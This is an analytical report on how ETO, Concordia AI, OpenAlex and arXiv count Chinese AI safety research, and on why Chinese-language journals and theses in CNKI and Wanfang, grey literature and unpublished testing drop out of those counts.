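# What arXiv and English-language data miss when they measure Chinese AI safety work

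## How are Chinese AI safety papers counted today?

AI safety research aims to get AI systems to do their job without harmful side effects. It ranges from making an image classifier reliable on noisy pictures to testing whether a large language model would help someone make a chemical weapon. Chinese universities, companies and state institutes do a fair amount of this research, and people who compare China with the United States often want to measure how much.

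Two organisations supply the main counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), runs a machine classifier over a very large collection of articles from every country. It finds that about 12% of the world's English-language AI safety articles have an author at a Chinese institution. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, keeps a hand-made list of Chinese papers on frontier safety, meaning severe risks from the most capable models. It finds that Chinese institutions released about 18 of these papers a month in 2024. The two figures measure different things, and each leaves out some existing work.

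### The databases, and how a paper gets a country

Paper counts start from records, which contain a title, usually an author list with institutions, and sometimes an abstract. An index is a searchable database of these records. Web of Science and Scopus are commercial indexes, while OpenAlex, launched in 2022, is a free and open one that many country comparisons now use. arXiv is instead a repository where researchers post their own papers, often before peer review, and much of machine learning appears there first. China also has its own large databases. China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is the biggest collection of Chinese-language journals, theses and conference papers, and some studies use another, Wanfang Data, as their benchmark for Chinese journals.

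ETO draws on the Merged Academic Corpus, a private database it maintains with CSET. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, it holds over 280 million articles from five sources: OpenAlex, arXiv, Semantic Scholar (an open index), Papers with Code (a site for machine learning papers and related resources) and The Lens (a commercial index that also tracks citations from patents). The sources do not include CNKI or Wanfang. The corpus contains many Chinese publications but misses many others that appear only in China-based journals. Earlier versions had better coverage, until ETO and other organisations outside China lost access.

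The five sources overlap, so software merges duplicate records. For example, it treats two records as the same article if they share a title and either a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign) or a year. This works less well when one record has a Chinese title and the other an English one, because the software must then rely on other details the records share. Some articles that exist in both languages may therefore be counted twice.

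ETO then assigns each article to one or more countries. According to the *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the public dashboard where ETO shows its counts, an article counts for a country if at least one author lists an organisation there. An article with two authors at the University of Texas and one at the University of Tokyo counts as one full article for the United States and one for Japan. Citizenship doesn't affect the count, so a Chinese researcher at Stanford adds to the American total.

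A joint paper counts in full for each country involved, so national shares can add up to more than 100%. A record with no usable affiliation counts toward the world total but not toward any country, which lowers every country's share. ETO has no country for 28% of the distinct organisations in its corpus, but how many articles this affects is unknown.

### ETO's classifier

No journal or arXiv category holds all AI safety work, so ETO had to decide what belongs. It defines the field as research on making AI systems do the job they were built for while causing as little unintended harm as possible in actual use. This deliberately broad definition covers robustness (whether a system copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs), explainability, bias, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and testing of deployed systems. It excludes research that uses AI to fight problems that exist without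 AI, such as crime or network intrusion, and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning.

Two models apply this definition. The first identifies AI articles. ETO trained it on the subject tags that arXiv authors and editors attach to papers, and ran it on articles from 2010 onwards that have an English title or abstract. The second identifies safety articles among those. ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles using the same definition, and agreed with ETO's staff on 75% of them. ETO then wrote 83 labelling rules, 69 of which look for keywords, text patterns or dates in the article's details. It used the rules to put rough labels on the marked articles and 15,000 unmarked ones, and trained the final model on those labels.

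ETO reports two measures of how well its model agrees with its human readers. Precision, the share of articles labeled as AI safety that really are, is 73.1%. Recall, the share of all AI safety articles that the model finds, is 79.8%. At those rates, a count of 45,000 articles would include roughly 12,000 that do not belong and miss about 8,000 that do. These errors would partly cancel, giving a true total near 41,000.

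That calculation is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the model is as accurate on the whole corpus as on the test articles, but ETO drew some of its hand-marked articles from safety-relevant conferences and workshops. Safety makes up only about 2% of AI research overall, so even a low false positive rate among the other 98% produces many wrong labels and lowers precision. A comparison between countries depends less on the total number of errors than on whether they are spread evenly across American and Chinese articles, but ETO gives only one pair of accuracy figures for all countries combined.

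The figure of 45,000 comes from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023. In that release, 30% of AI safety articles had American authors, 12% had Chinese-affiliated authors and 18% had European authors. Among top-cited articles (the 10% with the most citations each year), the shares were 44% American, 18% Chinese-affiliated and 17% European. ETO has since published figures for 2019 to 2024 on the *AI safety* page of its Almanac.

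| ETO's measure | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US share, all AI safety articles | 30% | 21% |
| Chinese share, all AI safety articles | 12% | 12% |
| US share, top-cited | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share, top-cited | 18% | 16% |

The newer release has 11,829 articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese-affiliated ones, which implies a world total of around 56,000. The American share is nine points lower than in the older release, which can't be a real one-year drop because the two windows share five years. The older release had about 13,500 American articles (30% of 45,000), more than the newer one, even though the newer one replaces 2018 with the busier year 2024. A likely explanation is that ETO updated its data sources and the software that matches authors to organisations in August 2025, according to the corpus change log. If the two releases fall on either side of that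 update, they are not directly comparable. The American lead over China fell from 2.5 to 1 to about 1.75 to 1, and at least part of that shift comes from changes in how the articles were counted.

Some of the growth is surely real. ETO reports that Chinese output grew 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States. Tsinghua University rose from fifth among producers in the older release to second in the newer one, behind Carnegie Mellon, and ranks first among producers of top-cited articles. ETO warns that its corpus may be materially incomplete for the latest two years.

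China's share of safety research is lower than its share of AI research overall. ETO's *The state of global AI research* attributes 36% of top-cited AI articles to American authors and 31% to Chinese authors, a much narrower gap than in safety. The difference could mean that Chinese researchers do less safety work or that more of their safety work appears outside ETO's data.

### Concordia AI's list

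Concordia AI uses a narrower scope, looking for Chinese papers on the risks that governments discussed at the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes a dataset of preprints and papers "with substantial contribution from Chinese authors". The dataset includes only papers that study frontier models, which in practice means large models or AI models for scientific research. Concordia AI acknowledges that this rule excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models, but accepts this so that it can be confident in its list. It sorts the papers into alignment, robustness, monitoring (which includes evaluations and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model) and systemic safety, which covers wider risks such as cyberattacks, deepfakes and scientific misuse.

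In May 2024 the list had roughly 130 papers from the previous 13 months, with nearly 15 a month in the last six months, up from 6 a month in the first seven. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) gives about seven a month for 2023 and 18 a month for 2024. Concordia AI defines key research groups as those with a senior author on at least three papers in the list, and their number rose from 11 to 24 between May and December 2024. The work is fairly concentrated. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* attributes roughly one in ten papers on the list to Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute.

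The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Concordia AI's chief executive Brian Tse, mentions a 2025 edition of the report, and Concordia AI released a 2026 edition with a companion website on 14 July 2026. The most recent monthly rate comes second-hand from the show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, in which the host Nathan Labenz recounts a trip he made in July 2026. The notes put the database at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026 and call this a more than tenfold rise from "a couple of papers a month in 2023". Concordia AI's own average for 2023 was about seven, so the rise is closer to seven- or ninefold. It is unclear from the notes whether the selection rules stayed the same throughout.

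The scope of the search is less clear. The methodology slide in the 2024 report mentions preprints and papers but doesn't specify whether the search includes Chinese-language journals. It refers readers to a guide in the database for further details.

### Why the two counts do not compare

ETO's 6,772 Chinese articles from 2019 to 2024 average about 94 a month, and given the growth rate, the 2024 figure is probably well above that. Concordia AI counts 18 a month for 2024. The two organisations' figures therefore differ by a factor of five or more, though they sound like counts of the same thing.

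ETO and Concordia AI get different counts mostly because they define AI safety differently. ETO counts a paper on making a small image classifier resist noise, but Concordia AI does not. Both count a paper that tests a large language model for power-seeking. Concordia AI's list is shorter, but it includes some papers that ETO's probably would not. For example, it includes papers on using language models to detect deepfakes, which ETO's definition would probably treat as applying AI to a problem outside AI safety.

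ETO and Concordia AI also disagree about what makes a paper Chinese. ETO requires only one author at a Chinese address, whereas Concordia AI requires a substantial contribution, which is a matter of judgement. Concordia AI counts Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory, among its key Chinese groups, but leaves ByteDance Research off its chart of where the groups are because researchers based in the United States did the relevant work. In ETO's data, the country depends on how the software reads the affiliation, and a record that lists only "Microsoft" would presumably be assigned to the United States.

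For comparing countries, the most important difference is that Concordia AI counts only Chinese papers. Its list can show growth over time but not China's share of safety research. Labenz guesses that the United States and the rest of the English-speaking world produce 50 to a few hundred comparable papers a month, a range so wide that China could be level or several times behind. ETO reports shares, but it defines the field so broadly that the figures are of little use for measuring work on catastrophic risk.

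### One word for safety and security

Counting is also difficult because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so the standard phrase for AI safety, 人工智能安全, covers both subjects. In English, AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, through accidents or misuse, while AI security means protecting those systems from attack or theft. Concordia AI excludes most security topics from its reports, such as data security and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Where a Chinese source is ambiguous, Concordia translates the phrase as "AI safety/security".

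Chinese officials use *anquan* even more broadly. In February 2024, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 issued a technical document on *anquan* assessments for generative AI, which mainly covered content that violates core socialist values, discriminatory content and commercial violations. Most English-speaking safety researchers would classify much of this as content moderation or censorship.

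Translations don't settle whether "safety" or "security" is meant, because translators choose differently. The official English text of the Communist Party's July 2024 Third Plenum decision refers to AI "safety", whereas some earlier documents used "security", as Concordia AI noted. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Chinese government put forward in early 2025 as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, has "safety" in its English name. But DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* quotes the association's website as describing its foreign peers as "AI security research institutions". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses both words in his translated title, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

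The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", which can make a count too high or too low. Someone who searches a Chinese database for 人工智能安全 will find articles on data protection and content control along with articles on alignment, and will overstate safety work in the English sense. An English-language classifier can undercount it. ETO's labelling rules rely heavily on keywords, so they might miss a Chinese paper whose English abstract uses "security" where an American author would write "safety". The size of either effect is unknown. A person who reads each paper can resolve most of these cases, which is one advantage of a handmade list.

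### Three kinds of missing work

What these counts miss falls into three kinds, and they differ in how much a determined researcher could recover.

Some of the missing work is ordinary articles and theses in databases that the count does not include, mainly CNKI and Wanfang. ETO limits the Almanac to articles with an English title or abstract. An article written in Chinese could meet that requirement if its journal prints an English abstract, but it would still be missed unless one of ETO's five sources had a record of it. The missing articles have titles, authors and dates, so anyone with access to the databases could count them by much the same methods.

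Other work is not published as papers. ETO's corpus covers peer-reviewed publications, working papers and similar items from sources such as journals and preprint servers, so it normally excludes reports that ministry institutes post on their own websites. China produces a good deal of this grey literature. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 that discusses biological and cyber misuse and loss of human control. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report by a major Chinese standards body on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. The report maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, also tests companies' models. ChinAI's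 *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that companies register, and CAICT runs the tests in June and July, then issues certificates and announces results. A researcher can collect such documents, but to count them alongside papers must first decide whether a certificate or draft standard counts as one paper, several or none.

The remaining work never becomes public. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and could match a published safety result to only 31 of them. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested those models privately, so the figure measures publication rather than testing, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable number for American developers.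 Some unpublished testing certainly exists, because Chinese rules require companies to put a chatbot through a safety and security assessment before offering it to the public. Regulators had registered 302 such systems by the end of 2024.

Some work is also presented in public without a paper that anyone can find. In July 2026 Labenz saw a talk in Shanghai, at an event alongside the World AI Conference, on isolating a model's hazardous capabilities so that its developers could switch them off. The podcast's producers later searched in English and Chinese and found no preprint, proceedings entry or write-up. Dozens of people may know the result, but no database includes it. ETO says it has "no way of knowing" how much research stays inside companies and the military.

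## Which research do arXiv and the English-language indexes miss?

Much of the Chinese research missing from English-language data appeared in ordinary Chinese-language journals. According to Chinese statistics cited in *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Chinese-language journals in the natural sciences published about 997,300 citable articles in 2023, while Chinese researchers published about 728,700 articles in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, the natural-science part of Web of Science. If few articles belong to both groups, Chinese-language journals carried about 58% of the combined total.

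AI research is probably published in English more often than science as a whole, because AI researchers publish so much on arXiv and at international conferences, which the journal figures leave out. The 58% figure is therefore a poor estimate for AI safety, but it does show that a source with few Chinese-language journals can miss more than half of what Chinese scientists write.

Whether a source counts an article depends on how it collects its records. arXiv relies on authors to submit their papers. Web of Science and Scopus select which journals to cover, and *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes both as favouring English and established journals, with patchy coverage of preprints and conference papers. OpenAlex is much less selective and gathers records from many places, so its gaps depend on which places it can reach.

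### What arXiv's rules keep out

Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has required every submission to be in English or include a full English translation, according to Physics Today (2026). Before that, a paper could be in any language as long as it had an English abstract. arXiv's volunteer moderators cannot judge papers they cannot read, and its leaders also argued that papers in English reach more people.

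Chinese research lost little from arXiv's new rule, because arXiv already received few non-English papers. Its administrators told Physics Today that such papers made up about 1% of submissions. At an average of 24,000 submissions a month, that is roughly 240 papers across all fields and all languages other than English. Chinese-language science journals publish about 83,000 articles a month. Much of the opposition to the rule came from French mathematicians, who had been submitting papers under the old one.

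Chinese authors may never have had the same freedom. An older arXiv help page, *Submissions in Languages Other Than English and Multiple-Language Submissions*, explains how to add a second-language abstract below the English one. This option is limited to languages that do not need extended Unicode characters, which would seem to exclude Chinese. It is less clear whether arXiv would have rejected a paper in Chinese with only an English abstract.

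Translation is now only a small obstacle to posting a new paper on arXiv, which accepts machine translation, according to Slator, a news site on the translation industry. An article already published in a Chinese journal is harder to post because arXiv requires the translator to have permission from the original's copyright holder, according to its *Translations* page. If the authors signed their rights over to the journal, the journal has to agree.

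arXiv accepts theses that contain new results, according to its *Policies for specific content types*. But a Chinese doctoral thesis would need a full English version, which probably keeps most such theses out. Under the same policies, arXiv normally refuses opinion pieces, proposals for future research and workshop summaries. Its list of accepted types does not mention standards or government reports.

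SSRN, a preprint server used mainly by social scientists, has a stricter language policy than arXiv. According to its help page *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*, it has refused all non-English papers since 1 December 2025, even those with an English title and abstract. This affects work on AI law and governance more than technical safety research.

arXiv's other recent limits have nothing to do with language. On 31 October 2025 it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review article, or survey, summarises other people's research, and a position paper argues for a view. Moderators had previously accepted both at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. arXiv's explanation was that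 generative AI had made such papers quick and easy to write. 404 Media quotes its complaint that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

Safety researchers write both surveys and position papers. Under the old practice, a group could post a survey of alignment methods as soon as it was finished. Now a journal or conference must accept the survey first, and if none does, it never reaches arXiv. A survey that has passed review at a Chinese-language journal must also meet the translation rule. The limit applies to authors everywhere, so it would change China's share only if Chinese researchers write more or fewer surveys and position papers than others do, or have a harder time getting them accepted. Whether they do is unknown. Either way, the limit makes arXiv counts from before and after late 2025 less comparable, even for a single country.

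On 21 January 2026 arXiv also began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, an email address at a university or research institute was enough for a first submission (Library Learning Space, 2026). A doctoral student in a large machine learning group at Tsinghua can ask a colleague for an endorsement, but an engineer at a provincial institute where nobody posts on arXiv may not find an endorser. The rule therefore probably affects most the organisations that English-language data already cover worst.

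arXiv's newest restriction is a tighter rate limit, which Boboris (2026) announced on its blog in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. As a stopgap, each submitter may send only two new papers a month from 1 October 2026. The astronomy blog telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies to the person submitting, so large teams can get round it by taking turns. Early evidence fits this, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, slightly more than in September.

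The growth behind these limits also affects how to read counts of Chinese safety work. According to Boboris, arXiv's monthly submissions nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, partly because AI tools speed up research. Concordia AI's list of Chinese frontier safety papers reportedly grew about threefold, from 18 a month in 2024 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026. Relative to arXiv's total, that rise is only 40% to 70%. This comparison is rough because the two periods do not line up exactly. arXiv also says its growth has been especially strong in computer science, so the part of the rise that reflects more interest in safety could be smaller still.

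### How much of China's core journals OpenAlex holds

OpenAlex matters more than arXiv for Chinese-language articles because authors do not have to submit their work to be included. It is also one of the five sources behind ETO's counts. Zhang and colleagues compared OpenAlex's coverage of Chinese journals with that of Wanfang Data. They searched OpenAlex for the 1,987 journals on Peking University Library's list of core journals, all published in mainland China and in Chinese. Searching by ISSN, the number that identifies a periodical, they found 734 (37%).

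They then counted the articles from those 734 journals across all years. Wanfang has 6,453,244 and OpenAlex has 1,545,929, or 24% as many. For 91% of the journals, OpenAlex has fewer than half the articles.

Coverage differs by subject. The study sorts journals by the Chinese Library Classification, which puts computing under Industrial Technology. Safety articles could also appear in general science journals, and AI governance articles could appear in law and social science journals.

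| Journal class | Core journals | Held by OpenAlex | Share of articles in the held journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Technology (includes computing) | 446 | 152 (34%) | 27% |
| General Natural Sciences | 188 | 76 (40%) | 35% |
| Politics and Law | 66 | 10 (15%) | 18% |
| General Social Sciences | 166 | 25 (15%) | 16% |
| All classes | 1,987 | 734 (37%) | 24% |

Multiplying the two percentages in each row gives an estimate of the share of articles that OpenAlex has. Of 100 articles from core journals in Industrial Technology, about 34 are in journals that OpenAlex includes, if the journals it lacks publish as many articles on average as the ones it has. OpenAlex has 27% of those 34, or about nine. The same calculation for law journals gives about three in 100, so Chinese writing on AI law is likely to be even harder to find there than technical work.

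The exact figures are uncertain in both directions, but the gap is too large for this to change the overall finding. Some articles are in OpenAlex without a usable ISSN, so the main search missed them. Zhang and colleagues found 192,108 of these by searching for DOIs instead, but even if all of them belonged to the 734 journals, coverage would rise only from 24% to 27%. OpenAlex also sometimes lists the same article twice, for instance in English and in Japanese from a Japanese database, which inflates its coverage. Wanfang is not complete either. One of the study's lead researchers works for Wanfang, which gave the team access to its full database, so the benchmark is her employer's product.

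The bigger problem for AI safety is that 24% is an average over all years. Coverage was best between 2000 and 2015, with a peak around 2010, and was much lower afterwards. More than 94% of the Chinese articles in OpenAlex came from its predecessor, Microsoft Academic Graph, which closed in 2021, and OpenAlex has added few since. Almost all research on the safety of large language models dates from after 2021, so OpenAlex probably covers well below 24% of the work published in Chinese journals on that topic.

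The core list leaves out lesser Chinese journals, theses and conference papers, and the study did not test how well OpenAlex covers them.

### Why indexed articles can still drop out

An article can be in OpenAlex and still not be counted as Chinese, because many records aren't linked to an institution. Zhang and colleagues found a linked institution for only 44% of the Chinese articles. Another 24% or so had an affiliation in plain text that OpenAlex had not matched to an institution. Of the nine computing articles left in the earlier calculation, about four would have a linked institution. ETO's own matching software may identify institutions for some of the rest, but not for the 32% of records that have no affiliation.

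Most of the records that OpenAlex took from CNKI's English-language site also name only the first author. If the second author of a Chinese article works in Singapore or California, these records don't show the collaboration.

References are in the worst state. Only 7% of the Chinese articles had any, and the number of references was usually wrong. Databases count citations from reference lists, so when the lists are missing, a paper that Chinese-language authors cite often can appear to have few citations. This could bias measures of top-cited work, such as ETO's, and lower China's share of top-cited safety articles even if every article were in the database. The size of the effect is unknown.

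Part of the cause is how China publishes. Most English-language publishers register their DOIs with Crossref, an agency that lets anyone download its records. Chinese journals mostly register with one of two Chinese agencies, and Zhang and colleagues report that neither offers open bulk access. The agencies also do not record abstracts or references. Anyone building an index has to collect the data from websites such as CNKI's, or from the journals one at a time. China has 5,211 scientific journals with 3,217 owners, about three-quarters of which own just one.

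Zhang and colleagues describe a journal on Xidian University's website and an unrelated one that claims the same ISSN. OpenAlex treats them as one publication, so a search for either returns articles from both.

### The fall in Chinese output that never happened

A constant gap in coverage makes a country's research output look smaller than it is, but a gap that changes size is more misleading because it can look like a change in the research itself. For example, OpenAlex's count of Chinese publications rose steeply until it matched the American count in 2011, then fell until 2016.

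To explain the rise and fall in China's English-language output in OpenAlex, Zheng and colleagues counted every article, preprint and conference paper from 2000 to 2023 that OpenAlex labelled as English for the ten most productive countries, about 43 million in all. None of the other nine countries showed a similar pattern. Web of Science and Scopus showed Chinese output growing steadily throughout.

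One possible cause was that OpenAlex had mistakenly listed foreign institutions as Chinese and later corrected the error. The team identified 301 institutions listed as Chinese that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016, and looked up the 50 with the most papers. All 50 were in China, so that explanation failed.

The other possibility was a change in where OpenAlex's records came from. The team found 4,506 journals with articles in the 2011 data and none in 2016. These journals accounted for about 41% of China's 2011 total, and 92% of their articles had come from CNKI. Among the journals that stayed in the data, the 50 with the sharpest drops fell from 55,536 articles in 2011 to 114 in 2016, and the source for 49 of them was also CNKI.

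Between 2003 and 2011, CNKI supplied 60% to 70% of the Chinese publications in OpenAlex. Its share fell to 34.7% by 2014 and 1.6% by 2016. When Zheng and colleagues removed every CNKI record, the rise and fall in Chinese output disappeared, and output grew smoothly.

These counts are rough reconstructions from the study's percentages. OpenAlex had about 548,000 Chinese publications for 2011 and 361,000 for 2016, an apparent drop of a third. Without the CNKI records, the count rose by at least 60%, from between 165,000 and 220,000 to about 356,000. Someone who saw only the total might have mistaken the smaller number of CNKI records for a decline in Chinese research.

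The CNKI articles were real research, and the 2011 data are arguably closer to China's full output than the 2016 data, but most of the articles were wrongly labelled as English. Zheng and colleagues checked 100 CNKI records labelled English from each of seven years and report that 99% were in Chinese. A table in their paper that adds 36 records from 2020 shows 700 of 736 in Chinese, or 95%. Among 898 papers from other sources, 43 were in Chinese, or about 5%.

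The mislabelling happens because OpenAlex works out a paper's language from its title and abstract. Chinese journals often print both in English, and the records that OpenAlex took from CNKI's English site carry the English versions. Zhang and colleagues also found that OpenAlex labelled 92% of the articles in their sample English and 5% Chinese, although every journal in the sample publishes in Chinese. They note that the labelling has since improved. Zheng and colleagues found many mislabelled papers from Indonesia too, but few from France or South Korea.

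The phrase "English-language" in a chart therefore needs checking. ETO counts an article as English-language if it has an English title or abstract, so some of the articles in its totals may be in Chinese. Few of those published since 2016 can have come from CNKI through OpenAlex. Zheng and colleagues wanted 100 CNKI records for 2020 as well, but OpenAlex had only 36, all of which they used.

It is less certain why the records stopped coming. Zheng and colleagues suggest that CNKI made its site harder to reach from overseas, which may have blocked the software that collected the records. They call their evidence circumstantial because they could not see inside CNKI's systems or those of OpenAlex and its predecessor. The closure of Microsoft Academic Graph in 2021 and CNKI's best-known restrictions on foreign users, which date from 2023, cannot explain the gap because the records had already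 been missing for years.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that researchers could exclude CNKI records by filtering on each record's web address. This gives a consistent series and is probably the right choice for studying growth over time. But it excludes most of the Chinese-language literature, so it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how much China publishes.

### How CSET and ETO lost CNKI

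For some years CSET's merged corpus included CNKI, so its counts covered Chinese journals directly, without relying on OpenAlex. CNKI was still included in 2022, but ETO later lost access to it. A CSET figure for Chinese AI research from 2022 and an ETO figure from 2025 may differ because the later one lacks CNKI. Putting them on one chart could make a change in coverage look like a change in research output.

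In spring 2023 CNKI also suspended overseas subscribers' access to several of its databases, including theses and conference papers, citing Chinese rules on sending data abroad. Its main journal database stayed open to them. But being able to read individual articles is not enough to count them by ETO's method, because ETO's classifier needs titles and abstracts in bulk, for whole fields and many years.

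The loss of CNKI helps explain why ETO limits its Research Almanac to articles with an English title or abstract, which makes the Almanac more consistent. The Chinese-language records left in the corpus are those that other sources happened to pick up, so a count of them would reflect those sources' coverage more than China's research output. ETO's classifier was also an obstacle because it was trained on arXiv papers that are nearly all in English.

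ETO's data may include Chinese AI articles from the early 2010s but not similar ones from the 2020s, because its classifier covers articles from 2010 onwards and OpenAlex still has CNKI records from before 2016 with English titles. If so, a long chart of Chinese AI research would understate its growth. ETO's safety figures for 2019 to 2024 avoid this inconsistency because the CNKI records had already gone by 2016, but they miss nearly all the safety research in Chinese-language journals in every year. The four sources besides OpenAlex may hold some of it, but how much is unknown.

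## What AI safety work is published in Chinese-language journals and theses?

CNKI probably holds a few thousand articles and theses on AI safety, in the broad sense that ETO uses. There seems to be no published count, so this estimate is based on counts of related subjects. The number that deal with the safety of large models, or with value alignment, is unknown. The articles that scholars have described in any detail are mostly about ethics, governance and military use.

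### How much AI research CNKI holds

East View, a Minneapolis company that supplies CNKI to American subscribers, published a promotional sheet around 2021 called *Rapid Developments in AI Research*. It lists nearly 167,000 journal articles and 27,000 theses related to AI, plus more than 4,000 conference items and 3,000 newspaper articles.

These numbers are rough. The sheet also lists about 52,000 AI articles for 1983 to 2016 and over 159,000 for 2016 to 2021, which add up to about 211,000, not 167,000. It lists more than 3,700 articles by Tencent staff, which is hard to believe because the company's engineers have little reason to write for Chinese journals. Some of the "articles" are probably patents, since CNKI had 37,000 patents on AI.

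Safety makes up about 2% of AI research in ETO's data. If the same share held in CNKI, East View's figures would imply about 3,300 journal articles and 540 theses on safety by 2021. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Many of the articles date from years when few people anywhere studied AI safety, which would make the true numbers lower. But the estimates also stop just before ChatGPT, and interest in safety has grown a great deal since.

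CNKI's effect on country totals is easier to see for AI research as a whole. *Counting AI Research*, a 2022 CSET data brief by Daniel Chou, compared AI publication counts with and without CNKI. At the time, CSET's merged corpus combined CNKI with Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph, arXiv, Papers with Code and the Dimensions index. In its summary of the brief, CSET concludes that China's lead in AI research output is greater than many English-language sources suggest.

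The summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size, though a later study of the same corpus allows a rough estimate. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) compared four ways of finding AI papers among 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards. One of them, a classifier that uses English titles and abstracts, identified 2.7 million papers. About 38% of these had a Chinese affiliation, 14% had an American one, and 19% had some Chinese text in the title or abstract.

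If every paper with Chinese text came from CNKI and had a Chinese author, removing them all would cut China's share from 38% to about 23% and raise the American share from 14% to about 17%. China's share would fall from 2.7 times the American share to about 1.4 times. The real effect of removing CNKI was probably smaller, because some of those papers came from other sources or listed no institution. But the study may have already excluded a good part of CNKI, because it included only publications with at least one citation link to another publication, and databases often lack the reference lists of Chinese articles.

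CSET's current figures are closer to the version without CNKI. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the many missing Chinese journals among the limitations of these figures.

ETO's classifier could process most of the Chinese literature if ETO still had the records, because most of these papers also have English text. Schoeberl and colleagues also searched the corpus with a list of 35 Chinese and 104 English keywords, which found 2.5 million papers. Of these, 26% had Chinese text and 96% had English text, so at least about four-fifths of the papers with Chinese text also had English text.

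Keywords are the main tool for identifying AI research among articles with no English text, and they work badly. In the same study, the keyword list found only half of the papers from top AI conferences, while the classifier found 81%. About 28% of the papers the keywords found were found by none of the other three methods, and an unknown number of those aren't about AI.

### Machine learning on Scopus and CNKI

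Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, searched Scopus for "machine learning" and found 4,365 articles with a Chinese affiliation. A search of CNKI for the Chinese term, 机器学习, returned 10,733 results. They took this as a sign of "rough parity" between the two literatures, and noted that Qingnan Xie and Richard Freeman had found the same for Chinese science in general.

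A ratio of nearly two and a half to one isn't parity, but the two searches were so different that the ratio doesn't mean much.

The Scopus number counts papers with an author at a Chinese institution, and its data stop at 2018. Ish and colleagues searched CNKI on 21 August 2019 and mention no cut-off year, so that search probably picked up several months of 2019, when the field was growing fast. CNKI also lets people search journals, theses, conference papers, newspapers and patents at once. Ish and colleagues call the 10,733 "results" and don't say how many were journal articles.

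Some articles are probably counted in both totals, because Scopus includes some Chinese-language journals through their English abstracts, and a search for "machine learning" would find those too. These differences all inflate the Chinese side of the comparison. Another difference has the opposite effect, because Scopus misses many preprints, and Chinese machine learning researchers post a lot of them.

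The estimate of parity may be about right, at least for 2019. But it is a poor guide to safety work on large language models, nearly all of which came later and from fewer institutions.

### What Chinese scholars have counted

Chinese scholars often survey a subject by using a program called CiteSpace to map the keywords and citations in database records, and several have done this for subjects close to AI safety. The clearest count comes from Han Ning (韩宁, 2024), whose *人工智能伦理的研究现状、前沿演进与治理对策* analysed 1,365 CNKI articles on AI ethics from 2014 to 2024, or about 125 a year.

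AI ethics and AI safety overlap only partly. An article on biased algorithms would count as safety under ETO's definition, but one on whether students should use chatbots for homework probably wouldn't. Even if all 1,365 articles qualified, they would equal only a fifth of the 6,772 Chinese-affiliated safety articles that ETO found for 2019 to 2024. Articles on robustness or attacks on models would add to the total, since their authors rarely describe them as ethics.

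Li Youhuan and Shou Songtao (黎友焕 and 寿松涛, 2024), in *基于CiteSpace的人工智能伦理风险研究进展*, compared research on the ethical risks of AI indexed in CNKI and Web of Science over the same years. Both literatures grew slowly, then quickly. The Chinese articles focused more on ethics in education and governance, and the foreign ones more on medical ethics, mental health and uses of the technology.

The abstract of that study also shows that English abstracts can mistranslate the Chinese. In Chinese, Li and Shou write that China's output is still catching up with the international level, but in the English version it is "aligning with" that level. Han's English abstract calls CNKI the "CNIC database". Such errors matter little to a classifier that only needs the topic, but they could mislead someone who reads the abstracts to learn what Chinese scholars think.

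*人工智能与公共治理* ("AI and public governance"), a 2025 study of ten years of articles in Chinese and foreign core journals, found two main lines of work. One treats AI as a new tool for governing, and the other treats it as something to govern because of its risks. Only the second has much to do with AI safety, but a search for "AI" and "governance" (治理) would return both, so counting the results would overstate the amount of safety work.

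A search for *anquan* returns even more unrelated work. *基于CiteSpace的智慧安全研究进展可视化分析* covers 148 articles on "smart safety" (智慧安全) published in CNKI's core journals between 2003 and 2023. Their main themes are smart cities, smart mines, information security, public safety and smart supervision. Work that uses sensors and AI to prevent coal mine accidents, for example, is about the safety of miners rather than the safety of AI.

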